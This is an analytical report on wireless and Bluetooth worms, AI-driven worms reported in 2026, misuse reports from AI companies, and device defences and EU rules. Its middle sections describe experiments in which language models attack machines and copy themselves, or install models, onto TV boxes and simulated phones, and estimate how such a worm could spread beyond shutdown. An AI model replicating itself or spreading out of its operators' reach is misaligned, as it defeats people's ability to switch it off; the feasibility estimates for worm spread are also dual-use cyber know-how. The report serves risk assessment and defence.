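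Sanatinia and colleagues simulated a worm that exploited this weakness along with WEP. It spread slowly because each PIN took three to nine hours to find. They estimated a range of 41 metres from their daytime measurements, but considered 90 metres plausible at four in the morning. At 50 metres, the worm infected 19% to 23% of the susceptible access points in 97 to 138 days. At 90 metres, it infected about a third in as little as 63 days.

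Their figures may overstate how densely connected the routers were. They placed each router at the point on their drive where its signal was strongest, and didn't correct for this as Hu and colleagues had. In the Back Bay neighbourhood, this gave each weak access point an average of 234 others within 50 metres. Even so, a worm that takes months gives manufacturers and internet providers time to react, unlike one that does most of its damage in a day.

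New routers usually come with WPA2 or WPA3 switched on and a password unique to the device, which makes a worm that guesses passwords much less plausible than it was in 2009. These defaults don't protect against a flaw in code that runs before the router checks a password. Routers are also still densely packed, and that density is what made the simulated outbreaks so large.

### Cabir, the worm that spread

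Cabir, a worm for mobile phones, spread by radio among the public. F-Secure's *Status of cell phone malware in 2007* (2007) explains that a group of hobbyist virus writers called 29A created it in 2004 to show that such a worm was possible, and that its author posted it on a website instead of spreading it. Within weeks someone had downloaded it and released it in Southeast Asia. It copied itself to other phones over Bluetooth and did no direct damage, although it drained the battery.

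Cabir didn't meet the requirement that a worm spread without human help, because the owner of the receiving phone had to accept a connection before it could install itself. It also spread only as fast as people carried it. TechSpot reported that travellers with infected phones had taken it to 20 countries, including the US, China and Russia.

In August 2005 the worm broke out at the World Athletics Championships in Helsinki. F-Secure received several independent reports of infections around the stadium, and Mikko (2005), in *Viruses on the stadium*, noted that much the same had happened at the Live 8 concerts earlier that summer. The percolation formula suggests why the worm spread well in crowds. With Bluetooth's range of about ten metres, it needed one vulnerable phone whose owner would accept it for every 70 square metres. That density is high for a city street, but in a stand where each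 spectator takes up one square metre, one person in 70 would be enough.

Yet Cabir infected only dozens of phones at the championships, according to an official at the telecoms company TeliaSonera quoted in SC Media's *Cabir passes deadly baton at athletics meet*. This was an old variant that could spread to only one phone at a time. F-Secure's research director told InternetNews' *Cabir Hits U.S* that the common variants were "very slow in spreading in the wild". F-Secure was still seeing the worm three years after its release.

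Phones were also a poor target because a virus runs only on the operating system it was written for, which is true of routers too. *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses* (2009) estimates that a Bluetooth virus for a system with 1% of the market would take several months to reach all the phones that could catch it. Viruses that spread by picture message were faster, but a major outbreak needed a system with a market share of about 9.5%, and the largest system then had less than 3%. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) still reports no real outbreak of any mobile virus, which suggests that Cabir's spread was minor.

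### Robots that could infect each other

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two four-legged and two humanoid robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the flaw was in the Bluetooth feature that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. The robots relied on encryption keys built into their firmware, so anyone who knew the keys could pose as an authorised user and run code with full control of the robot.

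Makris and Finisterre called the flaw wormable because an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without anyone's help. The flaw appears to meet the first two requirements, because the owner doesn't have to do anything and the robot's own radio can transmit the attack. But the code they published only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum describes no test in which one robot infected another. The two contacted Unitree in May, and it stopped answering in July. After they went public, the company said it had completed most of the fixes.

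A second researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found another way to hack one of the humanoids, the G1, in 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that the work took about three months and that the attack combined flaws in the robot's Bluetooth software and Unitree's cloud service. Laflamme tried it on two robots in the same room, so nobody knows how far an infection would spread from robot to robot. Unitree paid him $5,000 and fixed the cloud service within about two months. That probably blocks most new attackers, because they needed a key that the service had been sending out. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix, and The Hacker News (2026), in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, could not confirm that any firmware release had fixed them. None of these reports mentions a language model.

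With a range of 30 metres, a robot worm would need about 1,600 vulnerable robots per square kilometre to cross a city. A G1 costs about $20,000, and no city has nearly that many robots. In a warehouse 100 metres square, the worm would need only about 16, although the formula is rough for such small numbers. For now, the realistic danger is to one company's fleet, but robots move between sites, and an infected one could carry the worm with it, as travellers did with Cabir.

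### Why large radio worms have been rare

Halstead and Righetti named the exploit as the main bottleneck for worms on ordinary networks, and a suitable exploit is harder to find for radio. The exploit has to work without the owner's help, tolerate lost messages, fit in a device with little memory, and affect a product that is common enough in one place. Many radio flaws don't meet at least one of these requirements. Cabir needed people to accept it, and the Unitree flaw affects robots that are too scarce for a worm to spread.

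Radio worms may also slow their own spread. *Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) simulated worms on laptops and phones that connect directly to each other, and found a "self-throttling" effect that greatly slowed infection. This is probably because devices within range of each other have to take turns transmitting, so infected devices that are close together delay each other's transmissions.

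Attackers have mostly been able to take over devices through the internet, which is easier than doing it by radio. Two weeks before the Hue research came out, a flood of traffic against the internet company Dyn briefly cut off access to large parts of the internet. According to The New York Times, experts believed the attackers had taken over internet-connected devices, and a Chinese camera maker partly blamed weak passwords on its products. The attackers didn't need to be near any of the devices. Someone who wants a hundred thousand devices for an attack like that has little reason to develop a radio exploit as long as so many are exposed online.

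The Conficker worm searched for victims on its own network, on neighbouring networks and across the whole internet. *Hybrid Epidemics* (Zhang, Zhou and Chain, 2015) modelled the worm's first day from network data and found that none of these methods alone would have caused a successful epidemic. The two local methods reached machines that were close on the network rather than in space, but a worm that spreads only by radio has a similar problem. It has no equivalent of the global search, so it stops at the first gap it can't cross. An infected router also has an internet connection, which could carry the worm to another city if the attacker had a second exploit that worked online.

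The absence of a large outbreak is therefore only weak evidence that one couldn't happen. It partly reflects attackers' preferences, which could change if online devices became harder to break into. Among the devices studied so far, routers come closest to meeting all the requirements. They are always on, they transmit with more power than most gadgets, and some internet providers supply the same model to whole neighbourhoods. Having the same model throughout a neighbourhood greatly reduces the compatibility problem that Hu and colleagues left out of their main simulations.

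## AI-driven worms built in 2026, and what they would need to spread by radio

A worm that uses a language model might work out how to attack each device it reaches, so its author wouldn't have to prepare a version for every model of router. In 2026 a university team built a worm that adapts in this way, and Anthropic tested parts of another. The security company Calif used AI to write a more traditional worm for phones. All of these spread over ordinary networks or through an app, and none attacked a radio link, so they are only indirect evidence of what a worm could do to routers and lamps by radio.

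### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm built mainly at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge. It uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so no AI company can cut off the worm's access to it. The model was released in 2025 and fits on one data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs language models, with 80 gigabytes of memory.

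The worm examined each machine, identified a possible weakness, wrote an attack and, if the attack worked, copied itself to that machine. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks instead. The researchers released this one 15 times, for seven days each, into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some were published software flaws, and others were mistakes such as default passwords.

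On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Individual attempts failed much more often than one might expect from these averages.

| Stage | Attempts that got this far, over 15 runs | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started an attack | 954 | | 100% |
| Identified the weakness | 785 | 82% | 82% |
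| Gained full control | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Installed a working copy | 306 | 88% | 32% |

About one in three of the worm's attempts succeeded from start to finish. Guan and colleagues give 44% as the success rate over all attempts, but that figure covers only attempts in which the worm had already identified the weakness. The worm made up for failed attempts by trying again, often from a different infected machine.

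In 66% of the attempts that failed after identifying the weakness, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. In another 25%, it had identified the kind of weakness but couldn't find the component that had it.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up public information about these flaws, including instructions for exploiting two of them, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This is good evidence that the worm can use new instructions quickly, but weaker evidence that it could develop an exploit from only a description of a flaw.

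Nobody helped the worm during the seven days, but the researchers had done a lot beforehand. They wrote software that supplied relevant technical knowledge and handled much of the copying, because the model did neither reliably. They also made the network an easy target by leaving it without antivirus software or an active firewall and letting every machine reach every other. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, told AFP in an interview published by The Standard that a human still has to launch such a worm.

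In the main experiments, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs instead of on the infected machines. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up its own copy of the model on a captured machine with a GPU in 69% of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a GPU. Infected devices without one had to send their queries to a machine that could run the model.

### Television boxes as hosts

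Few households have data-centre GPUs for a worm to hijack. In a study published on 12 October, Anthropic examined whether cheap gadgets could run the worm's language model instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes several experiments, which Anthropic did not combine into one working worm.

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, across all of them. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* explains that they had to split the model because no box had more than 4 gigabytes of memory. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

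The researchers then tested whether a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, from small developer boards to Mac computers. Scripps News reports that when copies of the model were given notes from earlier attempts, the success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

The copying test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had removed the password protection, so it didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the devices couldn't hold it, and it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each one instead of copying itself. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing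 it.

The models that could do the whole job were therefore too big for the gadgets, and smaller ones couldn't do it reliably. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* quotes Anthropic as acknowledging, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The company projects that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, based on an index of general AI capability that may not closely track the ability to replicate. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates models, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

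### The Kimwolf estimate

To estimate how large such a worm could become, Anthropic looked at Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). At its peak, Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. It was conventional malware and contained no language model.

If every 15 boxes ran one copy of Gemma, two million boxes would run about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, which Anthropic equates to roughly 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. That is very little for two million devices. An attacker who wanted computing power could get it more easily by renting or stealing a few servers, but the boxes would have the advantage that nobody could switch them all off at once.

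The researchers call the estimate rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). They measured the speed with all the boxes on one local network. Boxes in different homes would be slower because they would have to exchange data over the internet for every token. Kimwolf's size indicates how many boxes a conventional attack could reach, but an AI worm might reach a different number.

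Slow speed is probably the biggest obstacle to spreading. Anthropic estimates that, at the boxes' pace, Qwen would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new device, and Gemma 71 to 150 hours. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the network could still keep growing if each device infected enough others, which means the reproduction number must exceed 1. A typical device would have to stay infected and switched on for more than a day to infect even one other.

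A worm would spread in less time than the total work required, because infected devices could work at the same time. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work by AI agents, even at 28 hours each. If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, one device would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. In practice it would take longer, since some attempts would fail and easy targets would become harder to find.

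### A worm that spread through phone calls

Calif used AI to develop its worm rather than to run it. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes an attack on WeChat, a messaging app that virtually everyone in China uses. In the demonstration, an Android phone called an iPhone and took over its WeChat account while it was still ringing. The iPhone then took over the account on another Android phone in the same way, and nobody had to answer either call. The caller had to be on the victim's friend list, but a worm that controls one account can call all of that person's friends.

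Each takeover lasted seconds, while Anthropic's boxes would need days. WeWorm exploits a known flaw with code prepared in advance and appears to contain no language model.

Calif says that its team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* raises the question of whether it took closer to three weeks. According to Calif's own timeline, its engineers learned of the flaw on 23 July, had attacked an Android phone by 30 July and an iPhone by 2 August, and finished the demonstration on 11 August. That is 19 days, including four when WeChat had banned their accounts. Calif's total of about nine days probably counts only working time.

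Calif writes that AI can already do most of the work, and that its people supplied the judgement about what to target and how to test it safely. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Assisted WeChat Worm Put 1 Billion Accounts at Potential Risk* gives a slightly different account, in which the AI found the flaw and the engineers produced the exploit. Calif used a mix of open-source and commercial models but hasn't named them. It also warns that AI is giving these capabilities to less skilled attackers. That may be true, but WeWorm isn't much evidence for it, because professional exploit developers built it. Kaiser's router exploit has the same limitation.

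Experts who had an exploit for Android needed three more days to produce one for the iPhone, a very different system. People with the same skills might adapt a router exploit to another model about as quickly, provided they had the router.

Tencent, which owns WeChat, protected every user at once by changing its servers, as Calif confirmed on 28 August. A radio worm would pass directly between neighbouring routers without going through a company's server, so it would have to be stopped on each router separately.

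### Five flaws instead of one

Papernot's main argument is that earlier worms each exploited a fixed set of flaws, so people could stop them by fixing those flaws. A worm that tailors its attack can exploit different flaws on different devices. It can also exploit mistakes that aren't software flaws, such as a reused password.

This could help a radio worm get past the percolation threshold, which was 11.5% of routers in the example district with 5,000 routers per square kilometre. Suppose five separate flaws each affect 4% of the routers, and no router has more than one. A worm that exploits only one flaw will die out locally, but one that exploits all five can infect 20% of the routers, which is enough to cross the district.

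The worm would also be harder to stop by patching. Fixing one of the five flaws would leave 16% of routers vulnerable, and fixing two would leave 12%, which is still just above the threshold. Manufacturers would have to fix three before the worm died out.

The 20% figure is correct only if no router has more than one of the five flaws. If the flaws occurred independently, some routers would have several, and 18.5% would have at least one (1 − 0.96⁵). If all five flaws were on the same routers, the share would be only 4%. The real share is probably between 4% and 18.5%, since a router that misses one update is likely to miss others.

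A worm can exploit five flaws without a language model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that some traditional worms carried several exploits. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, made a similar point to Engadget about Mirai, the botnet behind the 2016 attack on Dyn. Mirai already ran on routers and cameras with different processors, but people had to prepare a version for each type. Bailey expects AI to take over some of that labour, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. An adaptive worm would have a clearer advantage if it could exploit flaws its author hadn't known about.

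A worm spreading by radio would also have fewer flaws to choose from. A company's server may run many programs that other machines on the network can contact, and each may have flaws or configuration mistakes. A stranger within Wi-Fi range can reach little more than the code that handles messages before anyone logs in. Default passwords and badly configured websites, which the Toronto worm could exploit, are mostly out of reach until the attacker joins the network. The five flaws in the example would therefore all have to be in a fairly small part of the router's software, or in its Wi-Fi password.

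### What an infected router could send and compute

An infected router also has to pass the attack on. A worm that controls the main processor doesn't necessarily control the radio, which often runs closed software, as on the ESP32. If an exploit depends on unusual messages or precise timing, the worm might have to alter the radio's firmware too, which would be more work to repeat for each type of chip.

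Kaiser's exploit may be less demanding, because it uses messages from an ordinary Wi-Fi feature, but nobody appears to have shown an infected router using it to attack another router. The infected router would have to switch to its neighbour's channel, and if it had no spare radio, its own Wi-Fi would drop out while it did.

Running a language model on the router is much less realistic. At four bits per parameter, a model with nine billion parameters needs 4.5 gigabytes of memory. That is about 18 times the memory of a router with 256 megabytes, and a lamp has even less.

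The model could instead run on another machine, as it did for the devices without a GPU in Guan and colleagues' network and for the simulated Android devices in Anthropic's. An infected router could in principle use its internet connection to query a remote model. This would avoid the memory problem and most of the delay, but the worm would then depend on servers that defenders could find and disconnect.

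The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that a runaway AI can be stopped because it runs on equipment that people can turn off. He is clearly right about a worm that relies on a few servers. His argument is weaker for a model spread across two million TV boxes, whose owners don't know to turn them off. But a radio worm would probably need servers, because routers have too little memory to run a model.

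### Why slow thinking costs a radio worm more

The number of machines infected by an internet worm can keep doubling even if each infection takes days, but a radio worm can infect new devices only at the edge of the outbreak, so it spreads one hop at a time.

A worm with a range of 50 metres needs at least 116 hops to travel the 5.8 kilometres from the centre of Paris to its edge. At 28 hours a hop, that would take 135 days. With the same delay per hop, an internet worm could reach two million devices in about 25 days if nothing went wrong. Orange began updating its routers within weeks of Kaiser's disclosure, so 135 days would give a provider plenty of time to react.

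The worm might not have to work out the whole attack again at each hop. Tom's Hardware describes a possible hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine work and a model handles only unexpected conditions. On a street where 20 homes have the same router, the model would have to work out the attack once, and the other 19 infections could be fast. But a conventional exploit for that router would spread just as well there, so the ability to adapt would help least on such a street. It would help most in a district with many different routers, where the worm would repeatedly be delayed while the model worked out a new attack.

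### Failed attempts that crash the target

In the five-flaw example, 20% of routers have a flaw, and the worm must take over at least 11.5% of all routers, or 57.5% of those with a flaw (11.5 ÷ 20). The Toronto worm's results give a rough idea of whether that is feasible.

| If the worm takes over | Share of flawed routers infected | Share of all routers infected | Above the 11.5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
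| Every router with a flaw | 100% | 20% | Yes |
| As many as in a week of repeated attempts by the Toronto worm | 62% | 12.4% | Barely |
| As many as in a single attempt at the Toronto worm's overall rate | 32% | 6.4% | No |

The figure in the last row is probably a little low. Difficult machines accounted for many of the failed attempts, so the chance of success on a first attempt at a typical machine was higher than 32%. But even a 40% chance would give the worm only 8% of all routers. It can cross the district only if it usually gets more than one try at each router.

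A worm that spreads by radio may not be able to learn from a failed attempt and try again. When a login fails, the target normally returns an error message that a model can use to improve its next attempt. When an exploit corrupts a router's memory in the wrong way, the router may crash and return nothing, and part of its Wi-Fi may stay down until someone restarts it by hand, as with the flaw that Black Duck reported. Faulty code was the most common reason for the Toronto worm's failures, and over the air one piece of faulty code could put the target out of reach for hours.

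If a router restarts by itself, the worm could attack it again, but only from infected routers nearby. In Guan and colleagues' network, any infected machine could retry any target. A household might also become suspicious if its router restarted dozens of times in one evening.

Faulty exploits are common outside the laboratory too. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online after the October release of patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP. Defenders wasted time checking them. A worm that relied on similar code would waste attempts and crash some of its targets.

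Anthropic's tests with Mythos Preview showed that stronger models write better exploits. But Anthropic controls access to that model, and no household device could run a model that large. For now, a worm's author would do better to use a strong model beforehand, test the exploits on their own equipment and release finished code, much as Calif did with its three phones. The worm would then need no GPU, server or long pauses, but its author would need a copy of each common router and the skill to develop and test the worm.

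This is consistent with what several sceptics think. Varun Chandrasekaran, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, told AFP that Anthropic's findings were unsurprising, but that the biggest current threat was people using AI to improve their attacks, rather than AI systems going rogue. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, cautioned in Fortune (2026) that success in a laboratory is different from success in a real operation. Schneier calls the hijacking of household gadgets an old risk that AI makes faster and larger.

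Speed and scale could still change which devices are worth attacking. Papernot gives the example of a corner coffee shop with outdated computers that no human attacker would have bothered with. An old router model still used in a few thousand homes is similar. An expert wouldn't spend months developing an exploit for it, but might do so if a language model cut the work to a day. Several such exploits together could push a district above the threshold.

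## Reported misuse and the defences available

Companies that run language models can see some of what attackers ask for, and several publish what they find. Their reports describe a lot of hacking, but very little of it involves radio. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers spies, criminals, spyware vendors and weapons developers whom the company caught using Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. None of its cyber, surveillance or weapons cases involves someone using Claude to take over a device by radio or break into a car.

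### The cases closest to radio

One criminal used the companion-app route on a large scale. A French-speaking hacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, decompiled them and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Such a search would find secrets like the sleep mask's shared server login. The secrets gave access to companies' servers rather than to anyone's radio. An existing scanning tool did the searching, so it isn't clear how much the language model added.

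A Chinese-speaking group went further with firmware than Bishop Fox. It had Claude decrypt and unpack the firmware of network and security appliances, decompile it, guess where the flaws were, write exploits, and test them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group also tried to exploit appliances belonging to several governments. Two members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company. The same method should work on a Wi-Fi router's firmware, although testing a radio exploit would require a real router and a transmitter.

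The other cases involve radio or devices less directly.

| Who | What they worked on | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spies | A drone's vision system | Reverse-engineered it from a stolen software kit |
| Russia-based freelancers | A drone swarm, with a module for locating enemy drone operators by their control links | Loaded firmware onto development boards |
| A China-based military researcher | Software for planning the jamming of radars and communications | Simulation |
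| An Iran-linked actor | Known flaws in ships' satellite terminals, and a surveillance system that intercepts phone identifiers | Research and software design |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Electric-car chargers in people's homes | Claimed they could control the charging current after breaking into an energy company |

Anthropic notes that the weapons developers already had the hardware and the expertise to use it. The Russian spies also attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi, but they did this by using stolen administrator passwords to redirect the hotels' internet traffic, rather than by attacking the radio link.

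*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a broader study, gives a similar picture. It classified 13,873 actions by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year, using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the non-profit MITRE. The accounts used 482 techniques, and 69% of the accounts used Claude to help develop tools such as malware. None of the techniques the study discusses depends on radio or hardware. However, the researchers chose accounts whose activity they could map to ATT&CK, which mostly covers computers, phones and company networks, so someone who cloned gate remotes would fit it poorly.

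According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, first published in February 2024, a Russian state hacking group called Forest Blizzard used OpenAI's models to research satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. OpenAI later found China-linked accounts looking for public information on satellite communications and the locations of ground terminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) reported no evidence that the models had given those accounts any ability they couldn't have got from public sources.

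OpenAI's more recent reports are mostly about other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scams and influence operations, and CyberScoop found no direct hacking in it. The October 2026 report, described in CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, is about two influence operations.

In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had probably used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The flaw was in a web-based administration tool, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*. The case closest to wireless devices involved a Chinese group that used Gemini to speed up work on software for a relay network. The software listed mobile routers among the devices it could use, apparently to disguise where traffic came from.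 The summary mentions no attack over the air.

### What such reports would miss

An AI company sees only what people send to its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers may use several models in one operation. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI could see them preparing the software but probably could not see them using it.

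If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no company sees what they do with it. Some of the people Anthropic caught had already moved some of their work offline. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on local models, so banning his account didn't shut it down. The researcher who planned jamming connected his software to a model on an internal network.

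Radio attacks are probably harder to notice than most hacking, even when the attacker uses a model that runs on an AI company's own servers. A thief who wants to decode a gate remote can ask the same questions as its owner. None of the sleep mask owner's six messages would have looked suspicious coming from a thief, who would then use the answers in a driveway, where the AI company can't see. Victims may not notice either, because a simple gate keeps no record of who opened it and a cloned remote opens it without damage.

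The reports still provide some evidence. They describe many people who used a commercial model for obvious crimes when they could have used an open-weight one, and some were careless. If AI-assisted radio attacks were as common as AI-assisted phishing, the reports would probably include a few by now. The lack of cases suggests that such attacks are much rarer than attacks over the internet, but it doesn't rule them out.

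### Reaching a target through the neighbours

Radio attacks have usually required someone to go near the target and risk arrest. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers who had come to the Netherlands to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on site. According to the National Security Archive, a US indictment alleges that a colleague in Unit 26165 supported them remotely.

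Hackers from the same unit, better known as APT28 or Forest Blizzard, later found a way to attack without travelling to the target. The security firm Volexity discovered the attack in early 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, and published its findings in November 2024. The victim was in Washington, D.C., according to TechTarget (2024).

SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* describes how the hackers got onto the victim's Wi-Fi. They guessed valid passwords for one of the victim's online services, but the service also required a second proof of identity. They then broke into an organisation across the street and found a computer that was on its wired network and also had a Wi-Fi adapter. They used the adapter to join the victim's Wi-Fi, which evidently required only a password. They had also broken into a third organisation nearby,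 from which they could reach both of the others.

Volexity called this a "nearest neighbor attack". The hackers didn't need an SDR, knowledge of a private protocol or a flaw in the victim's Wi-Fi, and none of the accounts mentions a language model. The case shows that an attacker can get within radio range of a target by hacking a computer already there.

Suppose 20 organisations are within Wi-Fi range of a target and a hacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each. If the chances are independent, the hacker has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting into at least one. Language models could raise that probability considerably, because attackers in the threat reports use them to break into ordinary company networks. Models might therefore help a radio attacker more with hacking neighbouring organisations than with understanding radio.

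This weakens the common argument that a flaw is minor because the attacker must be nearby, as Philips said of its lamps, but only for the radios that ordinary computers contain, mainly Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. An office computer can't transmit at 433 MHz, so an attacker would still have to be near a gate or a Lutron dimmer to attack it. The adapter's firmware may also block the malformed messages that an exploit needs.

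MITRE's *Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) recommends requiring a second proof of identity for Wi-Fi too, and keeping the wireless network separate from the wired one. A second proof of identity would have stopped these hackers, who relied on a password, but it wouldn't stop an exploit that runs before the router checks any password, like the one for Broadcom's software.

### What 937 wireless flaws mean

Bastille Networks, which sells wireless security, counted 937 wireless flaws with CVE identifiers in 2025, up from 4 in 2010. Help Net Security's *Wireless vulnerabilities are doubling every few years* also gives the 2025 total as 932, and reports that wireless flaws have increased more than 20 times as fast as flaws in general.

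That comparison sounds more dramatic than it is. Wireless disclosures grew about 230-fold over 15 years, so by that comparison, all disclosures grew at most 11.5-fold. Wireless disclosures therefore grew about 44% a year, against at most 18% for all disclosures. The total wireless growth also looks enormous because it started from only four flaws. Wireless flaws are still just under 2% of the total.

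A disclosure means somebody reported a flaw, not that anyone exploited it. The number of disclosures rises when more researchers look for flaws, when companies become more willing to publish them, and when more products contain radios. The flaws also differ greatly. One from 2025 lets a stranger within about 14 metres pair with other people's wireless headphones and listen through the microphone. Another makes a Zigbee chip stop responding under heavy traffic.

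The count leaves out some of the flaws most relevant here. The Broadcom flaw has no CVE, and the Lutron remote's lack of authentication is a design choice that nobody would normally register as a flaw. The figures are also weak evidence about AI, because wireless disclosures grew by more than 25% in every year but one since 2016, and fastest in 2017, long before language models could help. Bastille expects attackers to use AI to pick targets and adapt published flaws, but the company would benefit if customers believed this.

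### Defences in the device

A defence is easiest to judge by the step of an attack that it blocks.

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated messages with a counter | Forging a message or replaying an old one | A relayed live exchange, or a flaw in code that runs before the check |
| A different key for each device | Using one extracted key against other devices | An attack on the device that the key came from |
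| Signed firmware | Installing altered firmware | Malicious code that lasts until the device restarts |
| Automatic updates | Exploiting a flaw that has a patch | A flaw without one |
| Replacing unsupported devices | Exploiting a flaw that will never get a patch | New flaws in the replacement |

Authentication is the best protection against the kind of help that models have given hobbyists so far. A model can work out a message's layout, but not the secret key used to authenticate it. An authentication tag computed with that key needs no return channel, so even a one-way product like Lutron's remote could use one. Authentication doesn't stop a relay attack, in which one thief stands near the car key and another near the car, and they pass genuine messages between the two in real time. A car can detect the relay by timing the key's reply, since radio waves take about a nanosecond to travel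 30 centimetres and the extra distance delays the reply.

Giving each device a unique key forces an attacker to extract keys one device at a time. At one extraction a day, getting the keys to 10,000 lamps would take 27 years, whereas a key shared by all of them would only have to be extracted once. A language model that teaches someone to extract a key in a day rather than six weeks is therefore very useful against lamps that share a key, but nearly useless against lamps with unique keys, because someone still has to get hold of each lamp.

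Signatures can protect firmware even if an attacker takes a device apart. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the device stores a public key that can check signatures but not create them. The Hue lamps lacked this protection because they contained the same secret that Philips used to prepare updates. Signing doesn't stop an exploit like Kaiser's from running, but it makes a restart harder for a worm to survive.

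Automatic updates matter more as exploits get faster to write. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable devices install a patch each week after its release. An attacker who needs ten weeks to turn the patch into an exploit will find about one device in a thousand still vulnerable, while one who needs only a day with a model's help will find 91%. Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows suggest that one day is now realistic for some software. Updates therefore have to be installed within days. Internet providers can do this for their own gateways, but the owner of a smart lamp who has to start the update in an app probably won't.

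### The European rules

The EU now requires some of these defences by law, under a 2022 regulation linked to the Radio Equipment Directive. Since 1 August 2025, new radio products that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device, have had to avoid harming networks and, where relevant, protect personal data and guard against payment fraud. The rules also cover wearables that handle personal data, so they would apply to a new sleep mask sold in the EU. They do not cover a simple gate remote that never connects to the internet.

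The Cyber Resilience Act is broader, covering nearly any product that exchanges data with another device or a network. That should include the gate remote, although cars have separate rules. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its main requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must supply security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Updates should install automatically by default where suitable, and manufacturers must tell buyers when support will end.

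Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are exploiting it, even in products they sold years ago. That duty wouldn't have covered Broadcom's flaw, which has no known attacks. The rule against known exploitable flaws, which doesn't apply yet, would have been more useful, because device makers kept shipping old copies of Broadcom's code after Broadcom had fixed it. But that rule won't cover products already on the market unless someone substantially modifies them, so the old routers will stay as they are.

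### Canada and the Flipper Zero

Governments can also try to restrict the tools. In February 2024, after a national summit on car theft, Canada's government said it would ban devices that copy the signals of wireless car keys, and named the Flipper Zero. Its maker replied that the device can't steal modern cars, because their keys send a code that changes with every press. By March the government was talking about restricting such devices to legitimate users. No outright ban followed, but in June 2024 Parliament made it a crime to possess or distribute an electronic device for the purpose of stealing a car.

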